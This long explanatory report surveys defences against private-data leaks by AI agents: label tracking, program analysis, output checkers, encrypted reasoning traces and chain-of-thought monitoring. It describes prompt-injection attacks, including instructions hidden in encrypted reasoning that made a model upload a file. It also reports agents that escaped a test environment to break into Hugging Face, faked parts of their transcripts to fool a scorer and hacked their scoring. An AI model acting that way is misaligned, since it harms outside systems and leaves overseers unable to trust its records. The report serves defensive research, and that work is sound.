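Kolluri and colleagues argue that the comparison is also unfair to label tracking because real products ask the user to approve an unprotected agent's consequential actions. A fairer test would count those approvals. With o3-mini, a basic agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals over the whole benchmark, counting only the tasks it completed. Adding labels and asking only when a call broke a policy reduced this to 32, and FIDES needed 19.

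They also measured what share of tasks each agent finished without asking anyone. The basic agent finished 24.3% without labels and 35.5% with them, FIDES finished 50.1%, and Kolluri and colleagues' own system, Prudentia, finished 59.1%. Prudentia is built on FIDES but tells the model about the labels and policies so that the model can plan around them.

### Newer models

All of these models are old. GPT-4o and o1 date from 2024, and o3-mini and o4-mini from early 2025. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) reports the most recent measurements, using Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 with a different system that tracks labels in a similar way to FIDES. On the Slack tasks, all four models resisted all 105 of AgentDojo's attacks even with the policies switched off. Stopping every attack in AgentDojo was good evidence for FIDES in 2025, but it would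 not show much today.

Labels may still be necessary. Zhou and colleagues note that OpenAI's automated attack system consistently got past the defences of GPT-5.5, a newer model than the one they tested. They therefore simulated the worst case by making the part of the agent that read a planted instruction obey it. Between 16% and 42% of the attacks succeeded without policies, depending on the model, and none succeeded with them.

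In the same runs, the policies still reduced the share of tasks that the agents completed, from 67–76% to 40–48%. Better models handle variables more skilfully, as o1 does compared with GPT-4o, but this doesn't help when the policy forbids an action that the task requires.

None of these experiments measures how often an agent that isn't under attack sends a private fact to someone who shouldn't have it, or how many legitimate messages the labels block in preventing that. These figures matter most for private reasoning, and developers can now collect them themselves. Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework as an experimental feature in May 2026, and its documentation describes a mode that tracks labels without blocking anything, so developers can see which calls the policies would stop before turning on blocking.

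The product version is simpler than the research design. It uses three levels of confidentiality (public, private and user identity) instead of lists of readers, and each tool has a maximum level it accepts. A booking tool with a maximum of "public" would protect the diagnosis. But a tool for writing to the clinic would have to accept the highest level, so it would also accept the user's bank details.

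## Avoiding labels that block everything

Under strict label tracking, an assistant that has read the medical profile can't ask the restaurant about parking. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the general problem label explosion. Everything the agent produces carries the most restrictive label, so the labels no longer distinguish one piece of text from another.

This problem is smaller in ordinary programs. A line such as `total = price + tip` depends on two values, so the result needs only the labels of those two. Christodorescu and colleagues call such rules "flow arithmetic" and consider finding them for language models an open challenge. Nobody can yet determine which parts of its context a model's text depends on, so the safe rule is still the one FIDES uses, which applies all of the context's restrictions to every output. Finer labels, such as a separate one for each website,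 don't help much, because they merge as soon as one model reads all the text.

In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case. In one version of their system, software blocked every message to a recipient the data's owner had not approved, and the owners ignored all requests for approval. The agent completed none of its 105 harmless tasks, such as giving general advice on supporting a co-parent.

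### Regenerating the response

Siddiqui and colleagues proposed an early way to avoid this problem in 2024. As Costa and colleagues describe it, software estimates which messages in the context influenced the model's response. The model then writes a new response from those messages alone, and the new response gets only their labels. If the profile didn't influence the question about parking, the assistant can rewrite the question without the profile in its context and send it.

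The second step makes this safer than trusting the estimate alone. If the software wrongly decides the profile didn't matter, the new response may be worse, but it can't copy anything from the profile because the model no longer has it. Costa and colleagues report that the new responses are about as useful as the originals, and say FIDES could accommodate the method.

For an agent, the software would also have to remove any reasoning trace the model wrote after reading the profile. Otherwise the diagnosis would still be in the context.

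The method doesn't help when the restricted data is necessary. The vegetarian meal depends on the profile, so the booking keeps the profile's label. The method can also leak a little information through its decisions about which messages to block. If the profile matters only for guests with an illness, the software will block messages for those guests and let other guests' messages through, and a recipient may be able to learn something from a missing message.

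### Auditing the agent afterwards

NeuroTaint, from *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026), also estimates influence, but only after the agent has acted. It is designed to read the agent's logs, including the reasoning trace, and work out which outside text affected which action. The paper focuses mainly on attackers' instructions, but the same method could trace a diagnosis into a booking form.

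NeuroTaint starts with the evidence that takes the least compute to check. When a tool returns a document, it adds a unique code to the document and later looks for that code in the agent's actions. It then looks for shared wording and similar meaning, comparing the actions first with the whole document and then with short pieces of it, because one sentence on a long web page barely affects the page's overall meaning.

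If none of this finds a match, NeuroTaint replaces the document in the log with a neutral placeholder and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the same call. This could catch the request for a table near the restrooms, which shares no words with the medical profile. But both the answer and its confidence score are the model's estimates. NeuroTaint also removes only one source at a time, so it could miss an action that either of two sources would have caused on its own. If the calendar lists a kidney clinic appointment, for example, removing only the profile might not change the table request.

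Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, information from a source was meant to reach or influence an action.

- NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 real flows and raised 16 false alarms.
- Ten of the 13 misses involved text whose meaning had faded through rewording or storage. The other three involved influence on the agent's decisions.
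- Most false alarms involved text on the same topic as the source, or facts that the model already knew.

The scenarios used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly old model. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, NeuroTaint found 55% of the intended flows. This figure understates its accuracy because a stronger model often stops an attack before any flow occurs.

Cai and colleagues also report that FIDES missed 92 flows and raised 106 false alarms. These counts are weak evidence about the real FIDES, because their version mostly checked whether a known source tool came before a known destination tool. It flagged nothing on four frameworks. The real FIDES uses cautious labels, so it should miss few flows of this kind but block many harmless actions.

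An audit doesn't reduce the number of tasks an agent completes, because it blocks nothing. It takes about a quarter of a second per run and could show a developer where an agent leaks, but only after the agent has shared the information, for example by submitting a form to a restaurant.

### Analysing a program instead of a model

Another approach is to have the model write a program for the task before it sees any private data. Software can analyse the program much more precisely than it can analyse the model. For the restaurant, the program might look like this:

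```
profile = private_data("medical profile")
veg     = ask_quarantined_model("Vegetarian meal needed?", profile)
book_table(time="19:00", vegetarian=veg)
send_message("Is there parking nearby?")
```

The booking depends on the profile through `veg`. The parking message doesn't depend on the profile, so it needs no medical label, even though it comes later in the same task.

*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system of this kind called GAAP (Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy). GAAP keeps private data in a database, and the model can refer to each item only by name. The model writes a Python program, and GAAP determines which private items could reach each tool call. If the user hasn't yet decided whether a recipient may have an item, GAAP pauses to ask, then stores the answer.

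The guarantee is deterministic and doesn't depend on the model behaving well. It even covers disclosures to the company that runs the model, but not private details that the user types into the request or what an observer learns from the timing of requests.

However, GAAP's permissions can be too broad. Its quarantined model's answer gets all the labels of the model's input, so GAAP would ask the user about sharing the medical profile with the restaurant rather than one dietary fact. Unless the user chose to allow this only once, agreeing would also let future programs send the restaurant the diagnosis. Storing "dietary needs" as a separate item would avoid this.

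Stanley and colleagues tried three prompt injections on 20 tasks, using GPT-5. None made GAAP leak. An ordinary agent added the user's social security number to its tool calls in 75% of tasks under one attack, and leaked in every task to which the other two applied. Without an attack, GAAP completed 76% of the tasks and the ordinary agent completed 81%. On AgentDojo, the benchmark that Costa and colleagues used, GAAP completed 65% and the ordinary agent 80%.

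GAAP also interrupted the user 39 times over the 20 tasks, or 58 times when it couldn't keep the user's answers from one task to the next. That is a lot, though the number should fall as the user reuses the same services.

### Checking the whole plan in advance

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a stricter version, a system also called SPA. The model writes one complete plan per request, in a small language with only six kinds of step. Software checks the entire plan before any tool runs and rejects it if any tool call would break a policy. The model never receives the tools' results and can't revise the plan.

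SPA also handles implicit flows. In a plan such as "if the user has kidney disease, book a table near the restrooms", every step inside the branch gets the profile's label, even if the step contains no medical data. The check happens before SPA opens the profile, so a rejection doesn't reveal the profile's contents.

On AgentDojo, SPA completed 53.0% of ordinary tasks with the label checks off and 29.0% with them on. On a version that spreads each task over several requests, completion fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. Most of the drop came from integrity rules, which stopped plans from using outside data in sensitive actions, such as paying the amount on an invoice. Completion would probably fall less in a system that checked only confidentiality.

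Turning the checks on reduced successful attacks from 4 of 949 to none. The measured gain in security was tiny because planning before reading anything untrusted had already stopped nearly all of the attacks. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attacks only weakly test whether a planted instruction can wait in storage and take effect later.

### The reasoning that produces the plan

GAAP and SPA both analyse the program but not the reasoning that produced it. This is mostly safe for the diagnosis, because the planning model reasons before the profile is opened. As in FIDES, only the quarantined model's trace needs protecting.

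It is much less safe for reasoning that is itself private, such as the plan to ask for seven o'clock but accept nine. The model writes both times into the program as ordinary constants. SPA gives constants the label of the user's request, and GAAP doesn't treat them as private data. If the program sends "We could also do nine" too early, the analysis doesn't mark that sentence as part of a secret plan. The same is true of a phrase from the developer's confidential instructions, unless the developer has given the request itself a restrictive label.

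Some tasks also can't be planned in advance. In one of Stanley and colleagues' tasks, the agent has to follow the instructions in a file. GAAP lets the model read the file, with the user's permission, and write a second program. The file's label then applies to everything in that program, so label explosion returns for the rest of the task. SPA avoids this by never letting the model plan again, but it therefore can't do such tasks.

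### Comparing each message with the records

Shim and colleagues' system, FlowSeal, lets the agent reason and act freely but intercepts every attempt to write or share something. Before the agent starts, the user or the software registers each sensitive record with its owner and the people who may receive it. A tracker notes which records appear in the agent's tool results. When the agent writes to a recipient whom the owner hasn't approved, a separate language model receives the relevant records and the proposed message, and outputs only SAFE or BLOCKED.

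The separate checker never sees the conversation, so an outsider can't persuade it to treat a leak as routine work. Shim and colleagues show why this matters with attacks that don't look like requests for information. In one, the attacker shares a page that mixes true and invented entries about someone's health and asks the agent to tidy it. The agent deletes the invented entries, which reveals that the remaining ones are true. This attack revealed 75.6% of the sensitive items when the defence relied on detailed instructions to the agent, compared with 2.3% against FlowSeal.

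FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks. When Shim and colleagues made the checker approve everything, completion rose only to 79.4%. But another of their attacks, which asks the agent to fill in part of a shared document, then revealed 24.9% of the sensitive items instead of 0.5%. So the checker prevents most of these leaks while lowering completion of harmless tasks by about seven percentage points.

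This defence made the agent too cautious when sharing was appropriate. In tests where the owner would have agreed to share, the agent delivered only 33% of the information, compared with more than 60% under the other defences, mainly because it asked for permission less often.

Shim and colleagues prove that a protected record can reach an unapproved recipient only if the checker makes a mistake. The interception is deterministic, but the decision to release a message isn't. They report that the checker sometimes misses paraphrases and blocks harmless messages that merely name a record. They also warn that an attacker could split one fact across several messages that each look safe.

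The restaurant booking is an awkward case for the checker. The checker is supposed to block anything derived from a protected record, so it should block the vegetarian meal until the user approves it, even though the restaurant needs to know about it. It might well allow the table near the restrooms, because that looks unrelated to the profile. Like any system that reads text, it would also have trouble noticing a number that is missing from a list.

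FlowSeal can catch a diagnosis that the model copies from its trace, because the diagnosis is also in a registered record, but it would miss a bargaining plan that isn't in any record. A developer could register the trace itself, but nearly every useful message derives from the trace, so the checker would have to block almost everything.

### Does FIDES rely on the model for enforcement?

In Costa and colleagues' algorithm for FIDES, ordinary software makes the policy check, and the language model's interpretation of the request cannot change the result. Shim and colleagues incorrectly write that the model performs all policy enforcement in FIDES, which would make the system vulnerable to their attacks.

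The shared-document attack might fool an agent under FIDES into trying to fill in part of the document. The confidentiality policy would block the write, because the attacker can read the document but isn't a permitted reader of the health record. Even the looser policy from Costa and colleagues' email tests would block it, because the agent has read text from an outsider.

Shim and colleagues didn't run FIDES, partly because it didn't fit their benchmarks. They are right that FIDES was designed to counter prompt injection, and it wouldn't protect against this attack if a developer set no confidentiality policy for the document tool. But FlowSeal depends more on a model's judgment than FIDES does, because FlowSeal uses a model to decide whether each message is safe.

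### Memory that outlasts a session

Labels are harder to keep when an agent has memory that lasts between sessions. Suppose the assistant saves the note "prefers vegetarian places, table near the restrooms". If the memory tool stores only the text, the label is lost when the session ends, and the note later looks like a harmless preference. NeuroTaint stores labels alongside the text and restores them later, but it still did worst on Mem0, a memory system for agents, where it found 7 of 10 flows.

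Data can also leave the agent and come back. If the assistant gives an airline the user's passport number, the airline's confirmation may include it a month later. GAAP therefore keeps a log of everything it has disclosed and to whom. By default, it assumes that a service may return anything the service has received, so the labels on that service's replies accumulate. Developers can reduce this by specifying, for example, that an airline never returns a password. The log can also grow without limit.

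An agent must also be able to find a stored item without reading it. SPA shows the planning model only a description of each item, such as "invoice details from Monday", and restores the item's original label when the plan retrieves it. With label checks on, later plans retrieved the item in 89.9% of the cases where it existed, so memory remains useful even when its contents are hidden.

*APPA* (2026) keeps a separate label for each run of an agent, so that what one run reads need not restrict the rest of a larger workflow. When a tool returns data without a label, *APPA* records the source as unresolved instead of guessing. Software can assign a label later, within a limit that the developer sets in advance. This is safer than treating unlabeled data, such as a medical profile, as public, but only if the label assigned later is strict enough.

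### Labels measured in bits

All of these systems use labels that either apply or don't. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests soft labels as one way to address label explosion. A soft label indicates how much information an output carries about each source.

The assistant requests a table near the restrooms for 60% of guests with kidney disease and 10% of other guests. If one guest in ten has the disease, each booking reveals on average about 0.09 bits about whether the guest has it. The question about parking reveals nothing about the disease. An ordinary label would block both messages, while a soft label would let software send the question and check the booking more closely.

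Choosing the limit is harder. In this example, whether a guest has the disease is only 0.47 bits of information, so a limit of half a bit per guest would let the assistant reveal it completely. A sensible limit depends on the secret, and software has to add up the leakage across all the messages that the same recipient can see.

FIDES makes a crude estimate of how much an output reveals when it labels a yes-or-no answer as carrying at most one bit. Such an answer never carries more than that, but it often carries far less. *GIF* (2026) aims for a closer measurement. It slightly changes the numbers that represent one part of the input inside the model and measures how much the probabilities of the model's outputs shift. A large shift means the output reveals a lot about that part.

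This could in principle measure the influence of a single sentence in the reasoning trace. But it measures the effect of small changes, and replacing one diagnosis with another is a large change. It also requires access to the model's internals, which developers who rent a closed model don't have. For now, soft labels seem more useful for choosing which messages to check more closely than for deciding on their own which to release.

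### The four approaches compared

The completion figures below come from different tests, so they should not be used to rank the systems. GAAP's baseline is an ordinary agent, SPA's is SPA without label checks, and FlowSeal's is FlowSeal with a checker that approves everything.

| Approach | What the software tracks | Is the guarantee deterministic? | Does it cover the reasoning trace? | Cost in completed tasks |
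|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regenerating the response | Which messages influenced it | Yes, against copying from the messages it removes | Only if the software also removes or labels the old trace | Responses about as useful as before, according to Costa and colleagues |
| Auditing afterwards (NeuroTaint) | The likely influence of each source on each action | No | Yes, as evidence in the log | None, because it blocks nothing |
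| Analysing a plan or program (GAAP, SPA) | Data passing through the program's steps | Yes, if the labels and policies are correct | No | GAAP: 80% to 65%; SPA: 53% to 29% |
| Checking each message (FlowSeal) | Which protected records the agent has read | Only the interception, not the decision to release | Only for registered records that the trace repeats | 79% to 72% |

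## Who may read the reasoning: users, providers and overseers

A company can also leave the reasoning trace exactly as the model wrote it and restrict who may read it, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all do now. This doesn't reduce the number of tasks the agent completes, because it blocks none of the agent's actions, and an overseer can still read the full trace. However, the model may still copy the diagnosis from its trace into the notes field of the booking form, where the restaurant can read it.

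### What the companies return

Developers usually reach these models through an API, which takes requests from the developer's software and returns the model's output. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw trace. A developer can ask for a summary written by a different model, but newer Claude models leave it out by default. Several of these newer models may also refuse to put their reasoning in the answer if asked.

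OpenAI doesn't expose raw reasoning either. It provides summaries on request, and may first require the developer's organisation to verify its identity. In Google's *Gemini thinking*, summaries are also optional and off by default. All three companies can also return an encrypted copy of the reasoning, as OpenAI does for Codex.

Some recent Claude models can also write progress updates between tool calls for the person watching the agent. A product can show an update such as "Checking whether Friday is free" and keep the rest hidden. The model still has its private reasoning in context when it writes the update, so the update can reveal that reasoning, as any other output can.

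The companies hide traces mainly to prevent distillation, the training of one model on another's output. Traces are especially useful for distillation because they show how to reach an answer. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* adds the safety argument that a copied model can gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards.

The trace may also contain harmful details that the answer leaves out. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 think about why some cars are easy to steal but answer only with advice for manufacturers. The answer was harmless, but the hidden reasoning listed weaknesses that a thief could use. A company could train the model to keep such details out of its reasoning, but that might also teach it to omit things a monitor needs to see. Restricting who can read the trace avoids that risk.

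Anthropic also cites privacy, but only as a reason to stop one customer from using another's encrypted reasoning. The concern about copying, rather than privacy, explains why customers can't read traces that contain only their own data.

### Why an agent needs private memory

The simplest way to keep a trace private is to delete it after each answer, and Panfilov and colleagues note that several companies offer this. But an agent often needs its earlier reasoning. Google's *Thought signatures* compares the encrypted copy to a "save state". The model pauses when it calls a tool, and the copy lets it resume the same line of thought when the result arrives.

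Hangman shows what an agent loses when it can't read its own earlier reasoning. Suppose an agent picks a secret five-letter word in its trace, shows the player five blanks, and then loses the trace. The player guesses the letter E. The agent should say yes if the word was "table" and no if it was "chair". But its context is the same in both cases, so the probability of a yes is also the same, and the agent can't reliably be right in both. Its replies satisfy noninterference perfectly because they don't depend on the secret word, which is also why it can't play the game.

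To play, the agent needs private memory, meaning text that affects its later replies but that the player can't read. The restaurant assistant needs private memory too. If it loses its trace after asking for a table at seven, it no longer has a record that the user would accept nine.

Older Claude models kept their reasoning only until the user's next message, while newer ones keep it for the whole conversation by default. OpenAI made a similar change with GPT-5.6. Keeping the reasoning helps agents with long tasks, but a diagnosis mentioned in it also stays in the context longer.

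The company can store the trace on its own servers between requests, and OpenAI and Google both offer this. Some customers don't want the company to store their conversations, however, and others manage the history themselves. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), in *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning*, explains that the encrypted copy solves this problem, because the customer stores the trace without being able to read or change it. (This is a different Green from the lead author of *Leaky Thoughts*.)

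### How the encryption failed

An encrypted trace should be useless outside the conversation that produced it. In May 2026, Matthew Green reported that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted encrypted traces in other sessions, even when the traces came from another customer's account. He concluded that each company probably used a single key for everybody. In one test, a social security number from one session's reasoning appeared in a session on a different account. But he couldn't reliably get models to reveal hidden secrets, and he thought the problem was modest.

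He reported this to both companies. OpenAI replied that it couldn't reproduce the result. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might warn developers in its documentation.

In August, Panfilov and colleagues recovered readable reasoning from the encrypted traces of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. They couldn't check every word, because only the companies have the originals, but the recovered text was close to the length the companies reported for the hidden reasoning.

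They then examined 6,708 agent sessions that people had published on the code-sharing sites GitHub and Hugging Face, often as research data. In 328 of them (4.9%), the hidden reasoning contained at least one sensitive item. The items found in real users' sessions included 62 API keys (codes that let software use an account), 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses.

Of the 704 sensitive items from real users, 64 did not appear in the visible conversation. Some may have come from the agent's memory of earlier sessions. Others may have remained in the encrypted copy after the user deleted them from the visible text. Asking the agent to remove private data could expose more of it, because the model often listed the values in its hidden reasoning while working out what to remove. A user who deleted every visible password could therefore still publish all of them in the encrypted copy.

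Encryption can also hide attacks. Panfilov and colleagues placed instructions inside the encrypted reasoning of a shared session. A model that continued the session followed the instructions and uploaded a file to an outside server. Neither the user nor a monitor that reads only visible text could have seen them.

The companies acknowledged the report, and by August the attacks no longer worked. Their current rules restrict where an encrypted trace can be used:

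| Company | Models that can use it | Accounts that can use it | If the earlier conversation changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model that wrote it and certain others | For four recent models, only the same account or a linked one | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 return an error unless the developer chooses to drop the reasoning |
| OpenAI | The same model family, but not a less capable model | The same organisation and, from GPT-6.2, the same end user | From GPT-6.2, OpenAI drops the reasoning |
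| Google | Compatible models | Compatible projects | Google drops the reasoning |

These rules make ordinary development harder. Developers often shorten a long conversation or change an agent's instructions halfway through, and either change can now make the agent lose its earlier reasoning. Google's *Thought signatures* describes leaving out mismatched reasoning without failing the request, so a developer might not notice the loss.

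### Leaks that encryption can't prevent

Even when a model's reasoning trace is encrypted in transit, the model has to read it, so anyone who can persuade the model to repeat the trace gets the text. Panfilov and colleagues therefore consider encrypted reasoning only "semi-hidden".

The length of the reasoning can also give a secret away. Matthew Green tested this with a secret in the developer's instructions that affected how much work the model had to do. The visible answer was always the same, but the amount of hidden reasoning and the response time differed, and either could reveal the secret. He points out that better encryption can't fix this.

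This resembles the leak through billing that Lampson described. The companies charge for hidden reasoning by the token, so customers have to know how long it was. Rounding the count would reveal less, but customers would have to trust a less exact bill, and the response time would still show roughly how long the model reasoned.

Hiding the trace doesn't stop rivals from copying a model's reasoning ability, either. Zhang and colleagues trained small models on traces that another model had reconstructed from GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries. One of the small models, Llama 3.1 8B, solved 52.4% of the competition mathematics problems in MATH500, compared with 16.4% when trained on the answers and summaries alone.

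That gap probably overstates the benefit, because training on bare answers can make a student worse. In another experiment by Panfilov and colleagues, it lowered a Qwen model's score on the same problems from 71.2%, its score with no extra training, to 61.0%. Training on traces reconstructed from GPT-5.4 mini instead raised the score from 71.2% to 76.0%, a much smaller gain than the Llama figures suggest.

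Withholding summaries as well would make the reasoning only slightly harder to reconstruct. Zhang and colleagues reconstructed the traces of DeepSeek-R1, whose real traces are public, and the wording overlapped with the originals by 53% with summaries and 49% without them.

A company still has some reason to hide its traces, because real traces are easier to use than reconstructed ones and the experiments used small student models. But hiding them gives only partial protection, which weakens the case for withholding them from an outside overseer who has agreed to keep them confidential.

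### Adding an overseer to the reader labels

Encryption leaves the AI company in control of who reads a reasoning trace. Reader labels would give that control to whoever owns the data, but software that applies them strictly can prevent the overseer from reading the trace.

In the restaurant example, only the user may read a trace that draws on both her medical profile and her calendar. A monitor can't read it, even to stop the agent from sending her diagnosis to the restaurant.

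If the developer has also labeled its confidential instructions for its own staff only, no one is permitted to read all three sources, so strictly no one may read the trace, including the user.

One remedy is to name the overseer as a reader of every source. Let R₁, …, Rₙ be the sets of people who may read each source, and let O be the overseer. The permitted readers of the trace are then

(R₁ ∪ {O}) ∩ … ∩ (Rₙ ∪ {O}) = (R₁ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ) ∪ {O}

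The overseer can read the trace, but this doesn't change anyone else's access to it. The restaurant still can't receive anything derived from the profile.

This works only if every source's label includes the overseer. If a single hospital refuses, or one tool still uses an old label, O is removed from the result and the monitor is locked out for the rest of the run. The remedy also gives the overseer more access than it needs, since the overseer is now allowed to open the whole medical profile, including parts the agent never used.

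Another remedy is to keep the original labels but make an exception for one channel, so that software may send the trace to the monitor whatever the trace's label. The monitor then sees what the model wrote but can't open the profile itself. This declassification should happen automatically for every trace. If the agent could choose which traces to release, it could hide evidence of its own misbehaviour. If text from a website could affect the choice, an attacker could keep the monitor from seeing an attack.

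The exception may protect less than it seems, because traces repeat so much of what the model reads. For most of the reasoning models that Green and colleagues tested, about half of the traces contained private data.

With either remedy, whatever the monitor writes needs a restrictive label too. Suppose it alerts the developer that the agent asked for a table near the restrooms because of the user's kidney disease. The alert may have prevented a leak to the restaurant, but it has revealed the disease to the developer's staff.

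The most private remedy is for the monitor to return only a fixed verdict, such as "allow" or "stop". The monitor, like the quarantined model in FIDES, has no tools, and a policy lets only its verdict out. With two possible verdicts, the monitor can reveal at most 50 bits of information over 50 actions. If it stops 1% of actions, it reveals at most about 4 bits on average over the same 50 actions.

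However, a person who sees only "stop" can't tell whether the agent was misbehaving or the monitor was wrong. No one can find out what the monitor missed, either. Text planted in the trace might also cause the monitor to answer "allow", and nobody would see that text.

A combination would probably work better than any one of these. The monitor could return a verdict on every action, release the full trace to a named investigator only after a "stop", and record who opened it. Investigators would also need to read a small random sample of traces from actions the monitor allowed, to estimate how much it misses. The agent's reasoning would then stay private for most users.

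The company that runs the monitor still receives every trace, even if its software returns only a verdict. Running the monitor on the AI company's own servers adds no new reader, because that company already handles the trace, but it leaves the company to check its own model.

### Who has a good claim to the raw trace

Users have a strong claim to know what an agent writes about them, since they can't otherwise tell whether a session is safe to share. Panfilov and colleagues argue that, commercial concerns aside, giving users access would also improve safety because many more people could look for problems. They suggest companies consider removing the encryption from older models. At a minimum, they want companies to disclose when personal information enters the hidden reasoning.

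But a trace may also contain other people's records, the developer's instructions or dangerous details, so giving every user the raw text would cause other leaks. A notice that the hidden reasoning contains a password would deal with the immediate danger without revealing the rest of the trace.

Deployers, the businesses that build and run agents on these models, have a different claim to see the reasoning: they are responsible for what the agent does, but usually have only summaries to check. Panfilov and colleagues found a considerable number of unfaithful summaries, though they don't give a rate. In one summary, Claude Opus 4.8 appears to work through a competition geometry problem step by step, but the recovered trace begins with the model recognising the problem and stating the answer.

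Summaries can therefore hide from an overseer how the model reached its answer, and they can also reveal secrets to a user, as Google's summary did with the password in Sam and colleagues' test. A deployer that needs raw traces can run an open model and store the traces itself, but it then has to protect them. Or the AI company could run the deployer's monitor on its own servers and return only verdicts, which would keep both the trade secret and the user's data in one place.

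Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous behaviour, are the easiest group to grant access to the reasoning traces. They can use invented users and invented medical records, so reading the traces exposes nobody's private information. The obstacle is commercial, and a contract that limits copying and the length of access could largely remove it. Without such access, researchers have had to leave the raw traces of several leading models out of their studies.

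### Investigating an incident

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* counts investigating incidents as part of oversight, alongside testing models before release and monitoring them in use. An investigator has to rely on what the company recorded at the time, including real users' data if real users were involved, because a live monitor or invented data can't serve as evidence of a past incident.

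An investigation can depend heavily on these records. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes the investigation that followed. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. They could not question the main model involved because it was no longer available.

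The transcripts weren't fully reliable. METR found that the agents had researched how to alter or delete the transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained passages that the agents had faked, and METR said it might have missed more skillful fakes.

Access also does little good if nobody reads the traces in time. OpenAI said its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but the system wasn't running on these agents.

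Companies could make stored traces harder to alter by protecting them the way they already protect encrypted copies. Matthew Green found that the API rejected any copy he had changed. The same check on a company's own logs would expose later edits, provided the agents had no access to the key, but it wouldn't expose reasoning that was misleading when the model wrote it.

Companies also have to keep the records long enough to examine incidents discovered months later. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that US state laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what evidence they must keep. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that making AI better must not make it harder to examine. In November they wrote that outside researchers had only recently discovered a May attack by OpenAI agents on the software service RubyGems.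 A company that deleted its traces after 30 days would have had none from the attack left to examine.

Keeping traces longer exposes more people. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy directly, whereas monitoring how a company trains its models does not. If private sessions contained sensitive items as often as the published sessions that Panfilov and colleagues examined, about 49,000 of every million stored sessions would contain at least one. The researchers expect sensitive data to be more common in private sessions.

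The risk of keeping a trace also depends on what the agent can do. An assistant that only books restaurants can cause limited harm, so a few weeks of records may be enough. Traces from an agent that can run code on outside servers may need to be kept for a year or more, encrypted and opened only for an investigation.

Encrypting copies of the reasoning traces could make it safer to keep them longer. If the customer keeps the copies and the AI company keeps only the key, neither can read old traces alone, and an investigator would need both to cooperate. This arrangement would fail if the company discarded its old keys, or if a customer who had misused an agent deleted the copies. For the most capable agents, an independent third party could hold the copies instead.

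## What overseers learn by reading the reasoning

Letting a monitor or an investigator read private traces is worth the risk only if the traces reveal something the agent's actions don't, such as its real reason for requesting a table near the restrooms. Whether they do depends on why models write down their reasoning.

### Why misbehaviour shows up in the trace

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues that models need to write out their steps on hard tasks and tend to do so on easier ones too. The paper is a collaboration between researchers at UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations.

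Current models have to write down intermediate results during long reasoning because of how they are designed. Nearly all are transformers, which process text through a fixed stack of layers, and information moves only upwards within the stack. A result from the top layers can get back to the bottom only if the model writes it down as text and then reads it. Suppose a model's layers can carry out at most 10 steps that each depend on the one before, and a task takes 50. The model needs at least five passes through the stack, so it has to write something down at least four times along the way.

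Korbak and colleagues think that many of the most dangerous things an agent might do, such as secretly copying itself to another computer, would require this kind of extended planning. They don't claim the written reasoning is necessarily readable. A model could in principle use ordinary words as a private code, but current models learned from human text and mostly use words as people do. A model could also write out only the harmless part of a plan.

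The argument doesn't cover easy misbehaviour, either. Copying a diagnosis into the notes field takes no planning, so an agent could do it without writing about it first. For leaks like this, an overseer has to rely on the agent's tendency to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to.

There is good evidence that models tend to reveal in their reasoning what they are doing and why. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in how their work was scored, and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to" after a prompt injection. Researchers have also learned from reasoning traces when a model was only pretending to have the goals its developers wanted, and when a test was failing because of a software bug.

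OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) offers the explanation that training rewards a reasoning model for its final answer and doesn't penalize what it writes before that, as long as developers don't train on the trace itself. This freedom probably also contributes to the privacy problem. Green and colleagues' models wrote down a user's age while deciding whether to share it, which is useful to a monitor but reveals the age to any outsider who reads the trace.

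Korbak and colleagues can't tell how much of the record so far comes from models needing to write out their reasoning and how much from their tendency to do so. The difference matters because the tendency could fade, for example if developers train models to keep their reasoning short, while the need lasts as long as the task is too hard to do without writing.

### Scoring a monitor

OpenAI defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. A more capable monitor or clearer reasoning traces from the agent can improve it.

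The usual measure is g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines as a simple product:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags. The true negative rate is the share of harmless cases that it lets through. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 bookings and reveals a health problem in 100 of them. The monitor flags 80 of those 100 and lets through 810 of the other 900. Its true positive rate is 0.8, its true negative rate is 0.9, and its g-mean², the product of the two, is 0.72.

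Multiplying the rates prevents a monitor that can't tell the cases apart from scoring well. A monitor that never flags anything would be correct on 90% of these bookings but would score 0 × 1 = 0. One that flags everything would score 1 × 0 = 0. A monitor that flags a share *p* of cases at random scores *p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 0.25, so only a score above 0.25 shows that a monitor does better than random flagging.

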